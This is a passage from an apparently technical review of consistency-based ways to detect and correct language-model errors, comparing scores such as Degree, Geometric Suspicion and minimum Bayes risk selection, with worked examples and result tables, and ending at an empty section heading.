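A high value means the answer resembles much of the batch. Lin and colleagues tried three kinds of similarity: word overlap, the probability that one answer entails the other, and 1 minus the probability that they contradict each other. The choice of similarity mattered more than the formula built on it, and entailment generally worked best. In one of their examples, a model asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating gave ten mostly poor answers, including "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds".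 These answers don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based similarity was high, but they don't entail each other either.

Xiao and colleagues point out that Degree is the arithmetic mean of an answer's similarities s_1, …, s_m to the batch, and they propose two other means:

- geometric: (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_m)^(1/m)
- harmonic: m / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_m)

The geometric and harmonic means both penalise an answer heavily for being very unlike even one other answer. Suppose answer A has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to three others, while answer B has a similarity of 0.6 to each. The arithmetic mean is 0.63 for A and 0.60 for B, so A ranks higher. A's geometric mean is only 0.43 and its harmonic mean 0.25, while B's are both 0.60, so B ranks higher on either measure.

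If word overlap is the similarity measure, this penalty can erase the ranking. "Cambridge" and "Stockholm" share no words, so their similarity is 0, and a single 0 makes both means 0. Every answer in the Meitner batch shares no words with at least one other answer, so all 20 would score 0 unless the software replaces zeros with a small positive number.

### Distance from a weighted centre

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, give a per-answer form of radial dispersion:

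RCS_i = ‖u_i − c‖, where c = Σ_j p_j u_j.

The u's are embeddings of length 1, the p's are weights that sum to 1, and a lower score means more agreement with the batch. The distance is Euclidean, unlike the L1 distance in their batch score.

With equal weights, c is the centroid, and ranking answers by distance from it gives the same order as ranking them by average cosine similarity. Degree, the arithmetic mean and the radial score therefore produce the same ranking if all three use cosine similarity.

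Unequal weights move the centre. In the frequency-weighted version, each copy of a text that occurs f times gets a weight proportional to f, so the copies have a total weight proportional to f². This can favour a wrong answer whose wording never changes. Suppose the eleven Cambridge answers all have different wordings but the same embedding, while the five Stockholm answers are all the same single word. Cambridge then has a total weight of 11 and Stockholm 25, so Stockholm is closer to the centre. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk by extracting the final answer from each response before embedding it, which removes some of the variation in wording.

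Another version weights each answer by the model's own probability for it, which makes it unusable with a model that returns only text. Semantic Density, a method that Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, has the same limitation. As Phillips and colleagues describe it, it estimates how the model's probability is distributed over a space of meanings and gives high confidence to answers in high-probability regions. A standard density estimate with probability weights has the form

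density(i) = Σ_j p_j K(d_ij) / Σ_j p_j,

where d_ij is the distance in meaning between answers i and j, and K is a function that falls as the distance grows. With equal probabilities, this is again an average similarity, like Degree.

The probabilities may not add much. In Nguyen and colleagues' earlier tests on four open models, Semantic Density predicted errors in the default answer with an average AUROC of 0.763, and Degree reached 0.766.

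### Eccentricity

An entailment model provides similarities between answers but no coordinates, so there is no centre from which to measure distance. Lin and colleagues construct one for their second score, Eccentricity:

1. Compute the normalised graph Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W holds the similarities and the diagonal matrix D holds their row totals.
2. Keep the eigenvectors of L whose eigenvalues are below a threshold.
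3. Use the j-th entries of these eigenvectors as the coordinates of answer j.
4. Measure the distance of each answer from the average of all the coordinates. A larger distance means less confidence.

The small eigenvalues carry the information about clusters. If answers with the same meaning have similarity 1 and all others have similarity 0, each cluster contributes one eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and the remaining eigenvalues are all 1. For an answer in a cluster of size n_k, the squared distance then works out as

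1/n_k − 1/m.

Larger clusters are closer to the centre, so in this case Eccentricity ranks answers by cluster size, just as Degree does. The two rankings can differ when similarities take values between 0 and 1.

### The three terms of Geometric Suspicion

Phillips and colleagues combine three measures into a score called Geometric Suspicion. They compute it from the same 15-dimensional embeddings x_i and 16 archetypes that they use for Geometric Volume.

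- Neighbour distance, L_i, is the average distance from answer i to its five nearest neighbours.
- Centroid distance is D_i = ‖x_i − x̄‖, where x̄ is the average of the 20 embeddings.
- Archetype rarity is U_i = Σ_k a_ik (1 − ā_k), where a_ik is the weight of archetype k in the mixture that approximates answer i, and ā_k is the average weight of that archetype over the batch.

A high value counts as suspicious on all three terms. The first and third terms were chosen for their results in the tests by error rate, and centroid distance was added after some batches were found to have several clusters.

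Archetype rarity is less different from the other terms than it may seem. An answer's weights sum to 1, so the formula simplifies to

U_i = 1 − Σ_k a_ik ā_k.

The sum is the average product of this answer's weights with those of every answer in the batch. The third term therefore also measures centrality, using archetype weights instead of embedding coordinates. If each meaning has its own archetype, U_i is 1 minus the share of answers with the same meaning as this one.

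This term is also unstable when a batch has fewer distinct answers than archetypes, because several archetypes can then coincide and the optimisation does not determine how to divide the weight among them. In the Meitner batch, Cambridge has a share of 0.55 and Stockholm 0.25. With one archetype each, their rarity is 0.45 and 0.75. But if four archetypes coincide at Cambridge and split its weight equally, each has a weight of about 0.14, and the rarity of Cambridge rises to 0.86, higher than Stockholm's, even though Cambridge is the most common answer.

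### From three ranks to one score

The three terms have different scales, so Phillips and colleagues replace each value with a rank-based p-value:

p_i = (1 + number of answers at least as suspicious as answer i) / (n + 1).

The count includes answer i itself. With n = 20 and no ties, the most suspicious answer gets 2/21, or 0.095, and the least suspicious gets 21/21, or 1. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values from separate tests, then gives the final score:

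S_i = −2 (log p_L + log p_D + log p_U).

An answer that is worst on all three terms scores −6 log(2/21), or 14.1. One that is best on all three terms scores −6 log 1, or 0. The system selects the answer with the lowest score.

The next table shows the results of applying these formulas to the Meitner batch, assuming that answers with the same meaning have identical embeddings, answers with different meanings have embeddings at right angles, and each meaning has one archetype. For Degree and Eccentricity, the similarity between two answers is 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 if they don't.

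| Answer (count) | Degree | Eccentricity | Neighbour distance | Centroid distance | Archetype rarity | p-value on each term | Geometric Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge (11) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Stockholm (5) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 4.5 |
| Vienna (2) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 8.6 |
| Berlin, London (1 each) | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 11.7 |

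Every score gives the same order as a count of votes. No answer reaches 14.1, because Berlin and London tie for last place.

Fisher's method gives a valid overall p-value only if the separate tests are independent, and these three terms are not, because an isolated answer also tends to lie far from the centroid and to rely on rare archetypes. If the terms were independent and each p-value were evenly distributed between 0 and 1, a score of 14.1 or more would occur about 2.8% of the time. If the terms agreed perfectly and no batch had ties, the last-placed answer in each batch would score 14.1, so 5% of all answers would have that score.

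S ranks answers within one batch. Even if its terms were independent, it would not be the probability that an answer is wrong, because the p-values compare each answer only with the rest of its batch. If a batch held 20 correct answers in different wordings, one of them would still rank as the most suspicious.

That ranking depends on the product of the three p-values, so one very bad rank can raise an answer's score more than three mediocre ones. An answer that is best on two terms and worst on the third scores 4.7. An answer that is the tenth most suspicious on every term scores 3.9, so the system would select it instead.

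### When density and centrality disagree

Phillips and colleagues justify combining several terms by pointing to batches that contain more than one dense cluster. In the Indonesia batch, for example, centroid distance favoured the correct cluster, but neighbour distance could not separate the clusters.

The simplified version of that batch has 6 answers of "Indonesia", 7 of "Unknown entity" and 7 different wrong countries, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two countries. Both repeated answers have at least five exact duplicates, so their neighbour distance is 0 and their p-value is 1. Centroid distance breaks the tie in favour of the correct answer, "Indonesia", which again gets a p-value of 1, while "Unknown entity" gets 15/21, which adds 0.67 to its suspicion.

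Replacing one "Indonesia" with another wrong country leaves each of the five remaining copies with only four duplicates, so its fifth neighbour is a different country and its neighbour distance rises to 0.2. "Unknown entity" now scores better than "Indonesia" on density, but "Indonesia" still scores better on centrality.

| Contribution to suspicion | Indonesia (5) | Unknown entity (7) |
|---|---|---|
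| Neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0 |
| Centroid distance | 0 | 0.54 |
| Total of the two terms | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On these two terms together, the wrong answer is now less suspicious, so the choice depends on archetype rarity. In another of the paper's examples, this third term led to the right answer, which was neither in the densest cluster nor nearest to the centroid but relied on common archetypes. However, Phillips and colleagues chose all their examples from cases in which the method corrected an error, so these can't show how often the third term helps.

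### How well does the score rank answers to one question?

To test this, Phillips and colleagues computed the AUROC of Geometric Suspicion separately for each question whose batch contained both correct and wrong answers, then averaged over the questions. They varied the number of archetypes, dimensions and sampled answers in turn. When they reduced the number of dimensions, they also used fewer archetypes, and when they reduced the number of answers, they used fewer of both.

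| Archetypes | AUROC | Dimensions | AUROC | Sampled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.555 | 2 | 0.519 | 5 | 0.540 |
| 8 | 0.556 | 5 | 0.534 | 10 | 0.550 |
| 12 | 0.556 | 10 | 0.552 | 15 | 0.547 |
| 16 | 0.556 | 15 | 0.559 | 20 | 0.556 |

The average would be 0.556, for example, if 60% of the questions had an AUROC of 0.70 and the other 40% had 0.34. This split is plausible because the three measures reverse at high error rates.

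The number of archetypes makes almost no difference. Even three archetypes in 15 dimensions reached 0.554. Phillips and colleagues explain that two of the three terms don't use archetypes. This implies that the third term has little influence on the result, or at least that it doesn't need a detailed description of the edge of the batch. Removing the term would test this more directly. The number of dimensions matters more, even with the number of archetypes held at three, probably because neighbour distance and centroid distance depend on it directly.

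A comparison with Degree also suggests that the combination adds little. Phillips and colleagues ranked the answers to each question by suspicion, discarded them one at a time starting with the most suspicious, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. Across their 16 combinations of model and dataset, this average is 46.5% for Geometric Suspicion, 46.1% for Degree and 43.5% for Eccentricity. Geometric Suspicion leads Degree by slightly more on MedicalQA, at 54.1% against 53.2%, and is marginally behind it on TriviaQA.

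Low scores within a question also occur with methods that don't use geometry. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four ways of measuring a model's confidence, using nine open models and four sets of reasoning problems. They measured how often confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong answer to the same question. The best method, which uses the probability that the model assigns to its answer being correct, scored 62.3%. Asking the model for a yes-or-no judgement scored 52.2%, although it had the best calibration of the four.

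### Why AUROCs pooled across questions are higher

Xiao and colleagues report much higher AUROCs for average similarity, measured by word overlap.

| Dataset | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spider (SQL queries) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each of these figures appears to pool the answers to all the test questions. CoQA and TriviaQA each contribute thousands of questions, so fewer than one in a thousand of the answer pairs compared in the AUROC would come from the same question. The AUROC would then depend almost entirely on how well average similarity separates easy questions from hard ones.

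Geometric Suspicion can't benefit from this because it converts values to ranks within each batch, which removes information about how much the answers disagree overall. Scores in an easy batch therefore cover much the same range as scores in a hard one. In a pooled test, Geometric Suspicion would probably do worse than average similarity even if it ranked the answers to each question equally well.

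The gap between 0.56 and 0.80–0.85 may also have other causes. The two teams used different models and similarity measures, and mixing six temperatures may have raised Xiao and colleagues' score. Measuring how much of the gap comes from pooling would require calculating both kinds of AUROC on the same answers.

Their comparison with Eccentricity also needs correcting. They report AUROCs of 0.18 on CoQA, 0.20 on TriviaQA and 0.31 on Spider, so far below chance that the sign was probably reversed. Reversing it gives 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, so Eccentricity equals the arithmetic mean on both question-answering datasets.

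Lin and colleagues come closer to separating the two sources of information, because they tested a batch score and an answer-level score on the same answers. Their batch score is a soft count of distinct meanings, computed from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of Degree, using entailment as the similarity measure for both.

| Model | TriviaQA, batch score | TriviaQA, Degree | Natural Questions, batch score | Natural Questions, Degree |
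|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 0.861 | 0.928 | 0.770 | 0.835 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.865 | 0.946 | 0.751 | 0.840 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.818 | 0.805 | 0.691 | 0.678 |

For the two older models, using the answer's position raises the AUROC by 0.065 to 0.09. For LLaMA 2 it adds almost nothing, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the batch score is slightly better. Lin and colleagues sampled LLaMA 2 at a temperature of 0.6 and the other models at 1, which probably made LLaMA 2's batches more uniform. About GPT-3.5 Turbo, 87% of its TriviaQA answers were correct, compared with 26% of OPT's, so its batches probably contained fewer stray wrong answers for Degree to detect.

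Even the gains for the older models don't measure how well a score ranks answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues compute one AUROC from the first answer to every question, another from the second answer, and so on, then average the 20 results. No comparison in that average involves two answers to the same question, so a score can do well on it even if it can't be used to tell which of the 20 answers to trust.

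## Can choosing a central answer correct errors?

Choosing a central answer corrects some errors, but it also replaces some correct answers with wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues reduced the error rate by an average of about 9 percentage points on questions whose samples included both correct and wrong answers. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) found a much smaller reduction, at most 0.2 points, over a whole set of trivia questions.

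### Replacing the default answer

Phillips and colleagues replace the default answer with the sampled answer that has the lowest Geometric Suspicion. This is a form of best-of-N selection, the general name for sampling N answers and keeping the one with the best score. They measure the benefit as

ΔH = (error rate of the default answers) − (error rate of the selected answers).

If the default answer to the Meitner question is "Stockholm", selection replaces it with one of the eleven Cambridge answers and corrects the error. But if the default answer is correct and the least suspicious answer in the batch is wrong, selection introduces an error. ΔH is the net effect, so correcting 50 errors and introducing 30 in 400 questions gives a ΔH of 5 points.

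### Voting, asking the model and minimum Bayes risk

Researchers were choosing answers by consensus well before they used embeddings to do it. Wang and colleagues, for example, introduced self-consistency, which takes a vote over the final answers. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) extends the idea to free text by putting all the sampled responces into one prompt and asking the model to pick the most consistent one. In one of its examples, the question asks for a list of names and no two responses give the same list, so a vote could not have picked a winner.

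Minimum Bayes risk selection is more general, and researchers have mostly studied it in machine translation. It needs a distance d(y, y′) that measures how bad it would be to return y if the right answer were y′. The risk of a candidate answer is its average distance to the N sampled answers,

R(y) = (1/N) Σ d(y, y_i),

and the rule returns the candidate with the lowest risk. An exact version would have to search all possible texts and also average over all of them. As *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) explains, practical versions therefore use the same samples both as the candidates and to estimate the risk.

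The word "risk" can mislead, because R(y) is the expected loss if the truth were a random draw from the model's answers. A wrong answer therefore has a low risk if the model gives it a high probability.

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that several newer methods are special cases of this rule. The choice of distance determines which one:

| Distance between two answers | Risk of an answer | Resulting rule |
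|---|---|---|
| 0 if they match, 1 if not | 1 − its share of the batch | Majority vote |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 1 − u · ū | Closest to the centroid |
| 1 − entailment-based similarity | 1 − Degree | Highest Degree |

Here u is the answer's embedding, which has length 1, and ū is the centroid. Degree with entailment, in the last row, is the main baseline used by Phillips and colleagues, so they are in effect comparing Geometric Suspicion with a standard form of minimum Bayes risk selection.

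The rules can disagree. In the simplified Indonesia batch, a majority vote returns "Unknown entity" and closeness to the centroid returns "Indonesia".

### Code, mathematics and summaries

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, tested a rule that groups the answers' embeddings into clusters and returns the answer nearest to the centroid of the largest cluster. They generated 512 answers per problem at temperature 0.7 and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. The table gives the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests.

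| Answers in the batch | Llama 8B, largest cluster | Llama 8B, asking the model | Qwen3-8B, largest cluster | Qwen3-8B, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| 64 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| 256 | 70.1 | – | 88.1 | – |

Asking the model works better for Llama with 8 answers but gets worse with 64, and 256 programs don't fit in the prompt. The clustering method doesn't have this problem, though most of its improvement comes from the first few dozen answers.

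On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing an answer from the largest cluster beat choosing one at random by up to 17 points. When Ontalvilla and colleagues embedded only the final answers, the method came close to matching a majority vote. It did consistently worse than the vote when they embedded whole solutions, because solutions with the same result can differ in wording and steps. Embeddings can therefore substitute for a vote where answers cannot be counted, but these results give no reason to prefer them where a vote is possible.

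Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried two simpler rules on MATH500. Taking the answer nearest to the centroid of the whole batch did almost as well as clustering first, while taking the farthest answer reduced accuracy by nearly 20 points in large batches. Both rules choose from answers to the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that an answer's position relative to other answers to the same question helps indicate whether it is correct. However, the farthest answer may often be one that rambles or breaks off, which would be an easy error to avoid.

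Clustering may have added so little because the method splits every batch into at least two clusters, even when all the answers agree. It picks the number of clusters that maximises the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method can't choose one.

All these gains are relative to a randomly chosen sample. A user would normally get the default answer, which is often better than a random sample. Tomov and colleagues report scores for the random sample, the default answer and the central answer. They drew 20 answers from each of four models and used a majority vote on TriviaQA. For summaries of news articles, they extracted the relations that each summary states (such as "Paris is the capital of France"), counted the relations on which each pair of summaries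 differs, and used these counts to choose the summary with the lowest risk. The summary scores are AlignScores, an automatic measure of factual consistency (higher is better).

| Model | TriviaQA errors: default | Random sample | Vote | Summary score: default | Random sample | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.2% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.8% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.869 |
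| Qwen3 4B | 63.6% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6% | 42.4% | 41.4% | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.840 |

On TriviaQA, voting recovers the accuracy lost to random sampling but adds almost nothing beyond that. Tomov and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, which may have given selection less varied answers to choose from than the plain temperature of 1 that Phillips and colleagues used.

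The summaries improve by 0.02 to 0.04 over the default, but choosing a sample at random already gives much of that gain, and for Gemma 3 4B it gives all of it. Any claim that selection beats the default answer therefore needs a random choice as a control.

They also tested choosing the translation nearest to the centroid when translating from Finnish to English, but it made no difference. For all four models, that translation scored within 0.001 of the default on COMET, a standard quality measure. The normalised centroid itself was closer than the default to the embedding of the reference translation (for Gemma 3 4B, at a cosine distance of 0.124 against 0.131), but it is a vector and can't be read as a translation.

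### Results for the least suspicious answer

The next table shows ΔH in percentage points for Geometric Suspicion and then for Degree, each with its standard deviation over three runs. Phillips and colleagues included only questions whose 20 samples contained at least one correct and one wrong answer.

| Dataset | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.9 ± 1.1 / 7.7 ± 2.5 | 6.0 ± 0.6 / 5.7 ± 0.8 | −0.5 ± 0.7 / −0.7 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 1.7 / 4.5 ± 2.1 |
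| ScienceQA | 6.2 ± 1.0 / 5.7 ± 0.6 | 2.8 ± 2.5 / 4.5 ± 2.9 | 3.7 ± 3.3 / 3.7 ± 3.3 | 8.0 ± 2.9 / 7.0 ± 3.0 |
| MedicalQA | 8.9 ± 1.6 / 7.0 ± 3.7 | 8.8 ± 0.6 / 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.0 ± 1.1 / 7.5 ± 2.2 | 5.2 ± 1.2 / 4.0 ± 3.0 |
| K-QA | 15.3 ± 2.9 / 15.1 ± 1.9 | 31.3 ± 3.0 / 32.2 ± 3.2 | 19.0 ± 7.2 / 15.3 ± 8.6 | 15.3 ± 3.6 / 12.3 ± 3.3 |

Geometric Suspicion has the larger gain in 11 of the 16 combinations and Degree in 4, with one tie. The average gain is 9.2 points for Geometric Suspicion and 8.8 for Degree. The difference between the two methods exceeds both standard deviations only for Llama on TriviaQA, where Degree is ahead. Eccentricity is clearly worse, with an average gain of 3.1 points and losses on TriviaQA and MedicalQA.

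On MedicalQA, the method of Phillips and colleagues leads Degree for all four models, but by only 0.9 points on average, although they describe its performance there as "particularly dominant". Repeating an experiment can change the result by as much. With the standard sentence encoder, the gain for GPT-4o mini on MedicalQA was 8.9 points in the main results and 9.8 in a separate test of encoders. The other three encoders in that test gave gains of 8.3 to 11.3 points, and the best was the smallest, with 22 million parameters. Changing the number of archetypes hardly affects how well the score ranks answers, but it moved the gain on TriviaQA between 4.6 and 6.4 points.

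The K-QA gains are much larger than the others, and the ranking may not account for all of the improvement. Even Eccentricity gained 20.8 points there with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perhaps a random sample would also have beaten the default answer on these questions, as it did for the summaries, but Phillips and colleagues don't report results for one.

On TriviaQA, choosing an answer at random probably increases errors. Keeping only two dimensions of the embeddings made the ranking close to random, and selection then raised the error rate by 1.8 points.

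### From mixed batches to a whole dataset

Every selection method gives the same result on batches that are all correct or all wrong, so it makes sense to leave them out when comparing methods. But leaving them out makes the gain larger than a user would see across all questions. If 450 of 1,000 questions have mixed batches and ΔH on those is 6.7 points, selection removes 30 errors, which is 3 points over the whole set.

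The TriviaQA and ScienceQA test sets have equal numbers of wrong and correct default answers, which can matter even more. The example below assumes that half of the wrong defaults have a mixed batch, roughly as Phillips and colleagues found. The other rates are invented: 40% of the correct defaults have a mixed batch, and within mixed batches selection corrects 20% of the wrong defaults and spoils 10% of the correct ones.

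| | Balanced test set | Model with a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong default answers | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, with a mixed batch | 250 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 20 |
| Correct default answers | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, with a mixed batch | 200 | 320 |
| Errors introduced | 20 | 32 |
| Total errors after selection | 470 | 212 |

The same selection rule removes 30 errors in the balanced set but adds 12 when the model's error rate is 20%. At these rates of correcting and spoiling answers, the rule helps only if the default answer is wrong more than about 29% of the time. Phillips and colleagues report only the net change, so their results can't show whether selection would harm any of their models in ordinary use. Separate counts of corrected and spoiled answers would settle this.

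### The ceiling on correction

Selection can't return a correct answer that isn't in the batch. Only about half of the batches with a wrong default answer contained a correct one, so even a perfect selector could have fixed only about half of the errors.

A selector based on centrality can correct fewer errors at best, because most batches with a wrong default answer have a high error rate, and wrong answers then tend to be the most central. Choosing the most outlying answer would not solve this, because the system has no access to the batch's error rate. In an ordinary batch, that rule would pick the worst answers.

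Phillips and colleagues examined how the gain depends on the share of sampled answers that are correct. For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they took the batches with a wrong default answer and calculated the median share of correct samples. They report a "strong positive correlation" between this median and ΔH but give no coefficient. The gain was lowest for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where these batches contained very few correct answers.

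Two things weaken the conclusion. K-QA supplies the four largest gains, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between K-QA and the other three datasets. A larger share of correct samples would also make a random choice more likely to be correct, so the correlation doesn't show that choosing by suspicion score works better than choosing at random.

Sampling more answers gave larger gains on TriviaQA. ΔH was 1.2 points with 5 answers, 3.1 with 10, 3.9 with 15 and 6.8 with 20.

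Phillips and colleagues explain that a larger batch is more likely to contain a correct answer. If 2 of 20 answers are correct, a random sample of 5 includes a correct one only 45% of the time. But the gain rises by 2.7 points from 5 to 15 answers and by another 2.9 points from 15 to 20, a pattern this explanation does not predict. Smaller batches also have fewer dimensions and archetypes, which may contribute.

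Raising the chance that a correct answer is among the samples doesn't make it central. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer rises from 64% with 20 samples to more than 99% with 100. But the wrong answer is the most common in nearly every batch of 20, and is even more likely to be the most common in a larger batch. Identifying the correct answer would require outside evidence, such as a search result or, for code, a test.

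### Selecting or declining to answer

A system can also use the batch to decide whether to answer. Xiao and colleagues call this selective generation, which means rejecting the questions on which the model is least confident. It can prevent errors even when no sample is correct, but it also withholds correct answers.

In the earlier estimate for GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA, a threshold on Geometric Volume flags 10% of correct answers and about 40% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 default answers are wrong, a system that withholds flagged answers removes 80 wrong and 80 correct ones. The error rate among the remaining 840 is 14.3%, down from 20%. This 5.7-point fall is much larger than the 0.2 points from voting on TriviaQA, but it leaves 160 questions unanswered.

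Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c, the system should decline to answer whenever the probability of error exceeds 1/(1 + c). In the example, withholding 80 correct and 80 wrong answers raises the total score if c is greater than 1. For a medical question c may be 10 or more, and at c = 10 the system should decline whenever the probability of error exceeds about 9%.

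Tomov and colleagues show how minimum Bayes risk can lead to abstention without a separate threshold. They treat each response as a set of items and measure the distance between two sets by counting the items that appear in only one of them. The set with the lowest risk contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If a model is asked which oceans border the United States and answers "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian" in three separate samples, no item reaches half, so the lowest-risk set is empty and the model abstains.

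This rule implies that c = 1. If there is one right answer, returning only that answer has a distance of 0 from the truth, returning an empty set has a distance of 1, and returning a single wrong answer has a distance of 2 because it adds a wrong item and omits the right one. A wrong answer is therefore as much worse than an empty set as a right answer is better.

On MAQA, a dataset of questions with several right answers, Gemma 3 4B's default answers had an average distance of 0.927 from the reference set. The rule reduced this to 0.729, while choosing the best single sample reduced it only to 0.838. The rule improved the F1 score much less, from 0.556 to 0.576, so some of the reduction in distance probably comes from leaving out doubtful items.

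### Checking the spread first

Phillips and colleagues propose combining the two approaches because centrality fails at high error rates:

1. Sample a batch and compute its Geometric Volume.
2. If the volume is high, conclude that few of the answers are reliable and decline to answer.
3. Otherwise, return the answer with the lowest suspicion.

They test detection and selection separately but report no results for the combined procedure.

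A large spread is a theoretical reason to decline to answer. If y* is the true answer, the samples' average distance from it is R(y*), which can't be smaller than the lowest risk of any possible answer. Tomov and colleagues use this to show that when the minimum risk is large, the samples must be far from the truth on average. A small minimum risk doesn't guarantee that the samples are close to the truth, because they may agree on a false answer.

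However, a large average distance doesn't mean that selection will fail. The two earlier batches of 20, each with 8 matching correct answers and perpendicular embeddings for different meanings, illustrate this.

| The 12 wrong answers | Mean squared distance from the centroid | Most central answer |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 0.81 | Correct |
| All the same | 0.48 | Wrong |

With any threshold between 0.48 and 0.81, the procedure declines to answer when the central answer would have been correct and returns the central answer when it is wrong. This happens because centrality favours wrong answers only when they repeat, and repetition reduces the spread. The check does help when nearly every answer in a batch is wrong and different from the others, since no answer has much support.

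A better check might use the margin between the two largest clusters. In the batch with 12 different wrong answers, the correct cluster leads by 7 answers, while in the other batch the wrong cluster leads by 4. A rule that requires a lead of at least 5 would answer correctly in the first batch and decline to answer in the second. But it would still return a wrong answer that has 15 votes against 5.

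## What happens when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer?

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the batch has the same geometry as a batch of identical correct answers, so no score based on distances between answers can detect the error. Such errors are common, and the one study that counted them found they were no rarer in larger models. Detecting them takes other information, such as token probabilities, internal states, a second model or a reworded question. Each of these catches some repeated errors but misses many, and some need access that commercial providers don't give.

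### Identical answers have identical geometry

Suppose one model answers the Meitner question 20 times with the single word "Stockholm", and another answers it 20 times with "Cambridge". The embeddings within each batch are identical, so every distance between answers, or from an answer to the centroid, is 0, and every cosine similarity is 1. Any score computed from these distances and similarities is therefore the same for both batches.

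The two batches do lie at different places in the embedding space, because "Stockholm" and "Cambridge" have different embeddings. But you would already have to know where Meitner died to tell which batch is correct.

Answer-level scores don't help either, because 20 identical answers get the same scores and selecting any of them returns the same error. Qwen3-8B came close to this situation on TriviaQA, where selection failed to reduce its errors.

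### How detectors perform on repeated errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They drew the samples at temperature 0.5 and counted two answers as having the same meaning if each entailed the other.

The low temperature makes more errors meet this definition. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, it gives them 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. The chance that all 15 samples give the more likely answer then rises from 3.5% to 40%.

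For each model and dataset, Tan and colleagues built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and another whose wrong answers all varied between samples. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. The table gives the AUROC on SciQ, the dataset of science questions. A probe is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict errors from a language model's internal states.

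| Method | Llama 3.1-8B, repeated errors | Llama 3.1-8B, varying errors | Qwen2.5-14B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5-14B, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 | 0.543 | 0.876 |
| Average token log probability | 0.633 | 0.819 | 0.548 | 0.752 |
| Asking the model | 0.625 | 0.763 | 0.529 | 0.674 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.747 | 0.858 |

Semantic entropy is the best training-free method for detecting varying errors, but it is close to chance on repeated ones. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5 on repeated errors, because some correct answers vary. If every repeated error has an entropy of 0, it can tie with a correct answer but never rank as more suspect, so the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that also have an entropy of 0. For example, if that share were 92%, the AUROC would be 0.46. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B is 0.543, which is above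 0.5, so some repeated errors must have had an entropy above 0, perhaps because Tan and colleagues computed entropy from a separate draw of ten samples.

The other methods also do worse on repeated errors, although none of them compares samples. A model that always gives the same wrong answer usually assigns it a high probability, and its internal states are more like those for a correct answer than they are when its wrong answers vary.

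Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On SciQ and TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. Faulty reference answers may partly explain this. If a dataset lists a wrong answer as correct, every model that consistently gives the right answer will seem to repeat an error, and using a larger model won't reduce the count.

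### Repeated errors in newer models

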